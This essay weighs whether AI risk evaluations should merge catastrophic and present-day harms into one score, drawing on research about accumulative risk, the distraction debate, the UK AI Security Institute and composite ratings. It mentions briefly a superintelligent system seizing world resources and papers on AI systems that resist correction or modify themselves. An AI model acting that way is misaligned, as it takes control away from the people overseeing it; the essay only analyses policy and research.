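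### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligent system seizes the world's resources to pursue a goal someone gave it. An accumulative catastrophe builds up slowly, as smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

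Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. People can hardly tell real news from fake, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

If a catastrophe could happen this way, privacy breaches and misinformation are part of catastrophic risk, and a measure that leaves them out will miss the build-up. The argument depends on small harms doing lasting damage to a society's ability to recover. A scenario can illustrate that but not prove it, and Kasirzadeh wants it tested with computer simulations. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19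 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that recovery becomes impossible. Her scenario includes AI-designed pathogens as well as the attack on power grids, and any decent measure of catastrophic risk would already cover both.

Even if the accumulative view is right, a composite score would be a poor way to detect the danger, because an average doesn't account for how the harms make each other worse. Suppose a blackout leads to collapse only if banks, hospitals and the police all fail, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing. The chance of collapse is $0.1^3$, or 1 in 1,000. If each chance rises to 20 per cent, the average doubles but the chance of collapse rises eightfold. If one chance rises to 58 per cent and the other two fall to 1 per cent, the average is also 20 per cent, but the chance of collapse is only about 6 in 100,000. Estimating the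 risk would require the separate figures and a model of how the failures interact.

Kasirzadeh's own proposal is closer to this than to an index. She describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which people assess social harms and catastrophes separately and dangers build up unnoticed in the gaps. She wants different bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do, with central oversight of the most advanced AI. An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), suggested ways that present-day AI could affect existential risks that researchers already recognised. An evaluator could include such links in a catastrophic-risk grade, for example by asking whether AI-generated misinformation would lead people to ignore instructions in a pandemic.

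The accumulative view is therefore a strong argument against studying the risks separately, and against relying only on laws that count harm from a single incident. But it doesn't support letting a good score on privacy offset a bad one on biological weapons.

### Shared causes and remedies

Many AI risks get worse for the same reasons. Grey and Segerie say that competition between companies, accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. A company that rushes a release may skip both its bias tests and its biological weapons tests, and secrecy makes both omissions harder to discover. Outside testing and protection for whistleblowers help with both. On this argument, separate scores divide one problem and encourage people to work on its parts separately.

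In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the range of research on AI safety. They found 2,666 papers by searching two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work up to 1 November 2023, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with problems caused by noise and outliers, such as classifiers failing when their data are corrupted. Other groups covered attacks on models, poor monitoring, and agents that do dangerous things while learning.

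"AI Safety for Everyone" concludes that AI safety continues the work of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It argues that defining the field by existential risk could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt predictions of such risk resist safety measures.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search partly favoured this result. They looked for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in many papers on reliable classifiers, although they removed papers with no clear safety motive. They also left out most preprints and all online forums, where a lot of work on catastrophic risk appears. The smallest of their eight groups includes papers on AI systems that resist correction or modify themselves, and a few directly on existential risk. They don't call for a single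 score, and write that existential risk still deserves research.

Researchers on AI safety and ethics seem to work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1 per cent of the links joined people in the same category. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, so Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile.

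The divide may be smaller than those figures suggest. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the best-connected 1 per cent of authors still lay on 52.9 per cent of the routes. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few authors having very many co-authors, which would happen without any divide. Roytburg and Miller also classed 51 per cent of authors as "mixed", meaning that their papers used keywords from both fields. But some separation remains, since only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random.

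Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Shared benchmarks would bring the fields together, and if a model had to pass both parts, a high score on one could not make up for a low score on the other.

Shared causes are a good reason to research risks together, but they don't require combining the risks in one score. An evaluator can assess whistleblower protection once and count it towards two grades. Some remedies also help with only one risk. For example, checking a hiring program for bias doesn't stop thieves from copying a model's weights. If shared causes explained nearly all of the differences between companies, a company with a high grade on one risk would usually have high grades on the others, as is mostly the case in the Future of Life Institute's index. Separate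 grades would then add little information about most companies, but readers could still use them to identify the unusual company that is careful about privacy but not about weapons.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

Some critics fear that concern about catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. A separate grade for catastrophic risk could have the same effect if it got all the press coverage and nobody read the grade for fairness.

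Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this argument into two steps. Talk of existential risk must first have certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI, and those effects must then distract people from present harms. They question both steps, arguing that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment and that more investment needn't mean less attention to present harms. They accept that talk of existential risk could distract people if it was very abstract and played down current harms.

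Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group saw five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introductory text. Two other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers.

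The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
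| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently reducing their worry about immediate harms. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not reappear in the larger third one. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

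These results are weak evidence about institutions. A person using a rating scale can give every risk a ten, but a ministry that spends money on testing for biological weapons can't spend the same money on bias. People also answered after reading a handful of headlines, not years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

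The British government narrowed the work of its AI Safety Institute in 2025. When the institute was set up in 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team for criminal misuse.

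In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. In the same article, Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, worried instead that superficial checks in the name of security would clear AI systems for military use before they were ready.

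The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the AI Security Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted it had always focused on security, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias through other projects, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and that the government could not ignore risks from AI models themselves, as opposed to people who misuse them. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government website, so it is no longer part of the department that promised to handle bias.

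This case shows that a government can drop one subject when it gives another its own institution. It is weaker evidence that the government did so out of concern about catastrophe. Ministers talked mostly about national security, crime and economic growth, and the institute kept fraud, which is rarely catastrophic. Neither the announcement nor Kyle's letter includes figures for government spending on bias before and after the change. One figure for all spending on "safe AI" could hide a cut to work on bias, so people who worry about neglect of present harms also have a reason to want separate figures, even if they want one institution to cover everything.

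### Uncertain evidence and exact-looking numbers

Kasirzadeh notes that data on unprecedented risks are scarce and that numbers describe these complicated threats poorly. Readers may still treat the numbers as exact. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. People now quote this figure as "p(doom)", although it summarises opinions and nobody can check it against past extinctions. A separate score of 20 out of 100 for a company's work on catastrophic risk could mislead readers in the same way.

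Putting that score into a total doesn't make it any more reliable, though. The invented companies A and B scored 20 and 70 on catastrophic risk and 72.5 and 70 overall. Suppose the catastrophic-risk scores have a standard error (a typical size of mistake) of 20 points, the other three scores have standard errors of 3, and the errors are independent. The standard error of each total is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{20^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 + 3^2}}{4} \approx 5.2$$

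The total looks almost four times as precise as the catastrophic-risk score, but it contains no more information about catastrophic risk. It also distinguishes the companies less clearly. Their catastrophic-risk scores differ by 50 points, with a standard error of about 28 for the difference. Their totals differ by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 7.

A total also needs weights, and people disagree about those even when the data are good. The American government gives nursing homes one to five stars, using weights based on expert advice. In *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star*, Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020) derived alternative weights by asking 4,310 people, mostly relatives of residents, how much further they would travel to visit a home with better care. They applied both sets of weights to the same indicators for 10,676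 homes. The two sets gave the same rating to about half the homes on clinical quality, and to only 42 per cent when staffing and inspections also counted.

Weak evidence is a reason to avoid precise scores for catastrophic risk, whether alone or as part of a total, but evaluators can still study the risk separately. They can publish a range instead of a single number, or report facts such as whether a company has tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons and whether outsiders could repeat the tests.

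### The publicity value of a single grade

The best argument for a total score is that people notice it. Detailed quality measures for American nursing homes had been public since 2002 but had little effect on which homes people chose. In December 2008 the government added star ratings, which combined 12 measures. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016), in *Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings*, studied more than 16,000 homes and 2.3 million admissions between 2005 and 2010. After the change, one-star homes typically lost 8 per cent of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4 per cent. Because the detailed measures were already public, the summary itself probably caused these shifts. *Consumer Response to Composite Ratings of Nursing Home Quality* also found that homes gained admissions when they received an extra star.

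College rankings have a similar effect. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2013) found that rising one place in the *U.S. News* ranking increased a college's applications by one percentage point. They also found that the rankings had no effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, even though readers got the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks. A table of 37 indicators for AI companies would probably have no effect either.

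This evidence comes from families and students, who each had to choose one place. Journalists and regulators may read AI ratings differently, and a regulator can act on several findings at once. The studies also don't show that a popular grade has to mix unrelated subjects. A grade for catastrophic risk alone would be as short as an overall grade, and a newspaper could rank companies by it just as easily. The value of publicity is therefore a reason not to publish only a long table, but a much weaker reason not to publish a few separate grades.

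An evaluator could instead publish both the total and its parts. This would attract attention, keep present harms in the headline grade, and let specialists apply their own weights. It would not show how small harms combine into a catastrophe, because neither the total nor the parts measure those interactions. It also would not make weak evidence stronger, though the evaluator could give an uncertainty range for each part.

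Publishing the parts alongside the combined score also doesn't ensure that anyone reads them. Families choosing nursing homes had the detailed measures and the stars on the same website, and they responded to the stars. The star for health inspections is based on routine surveys and complaint investigations. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* found that this star closely followed the routine surveys and often differed from what the complaint investigations alone would have given. A family looking only at the star could choose a home without knowing that it had done badly in complaint investigations.
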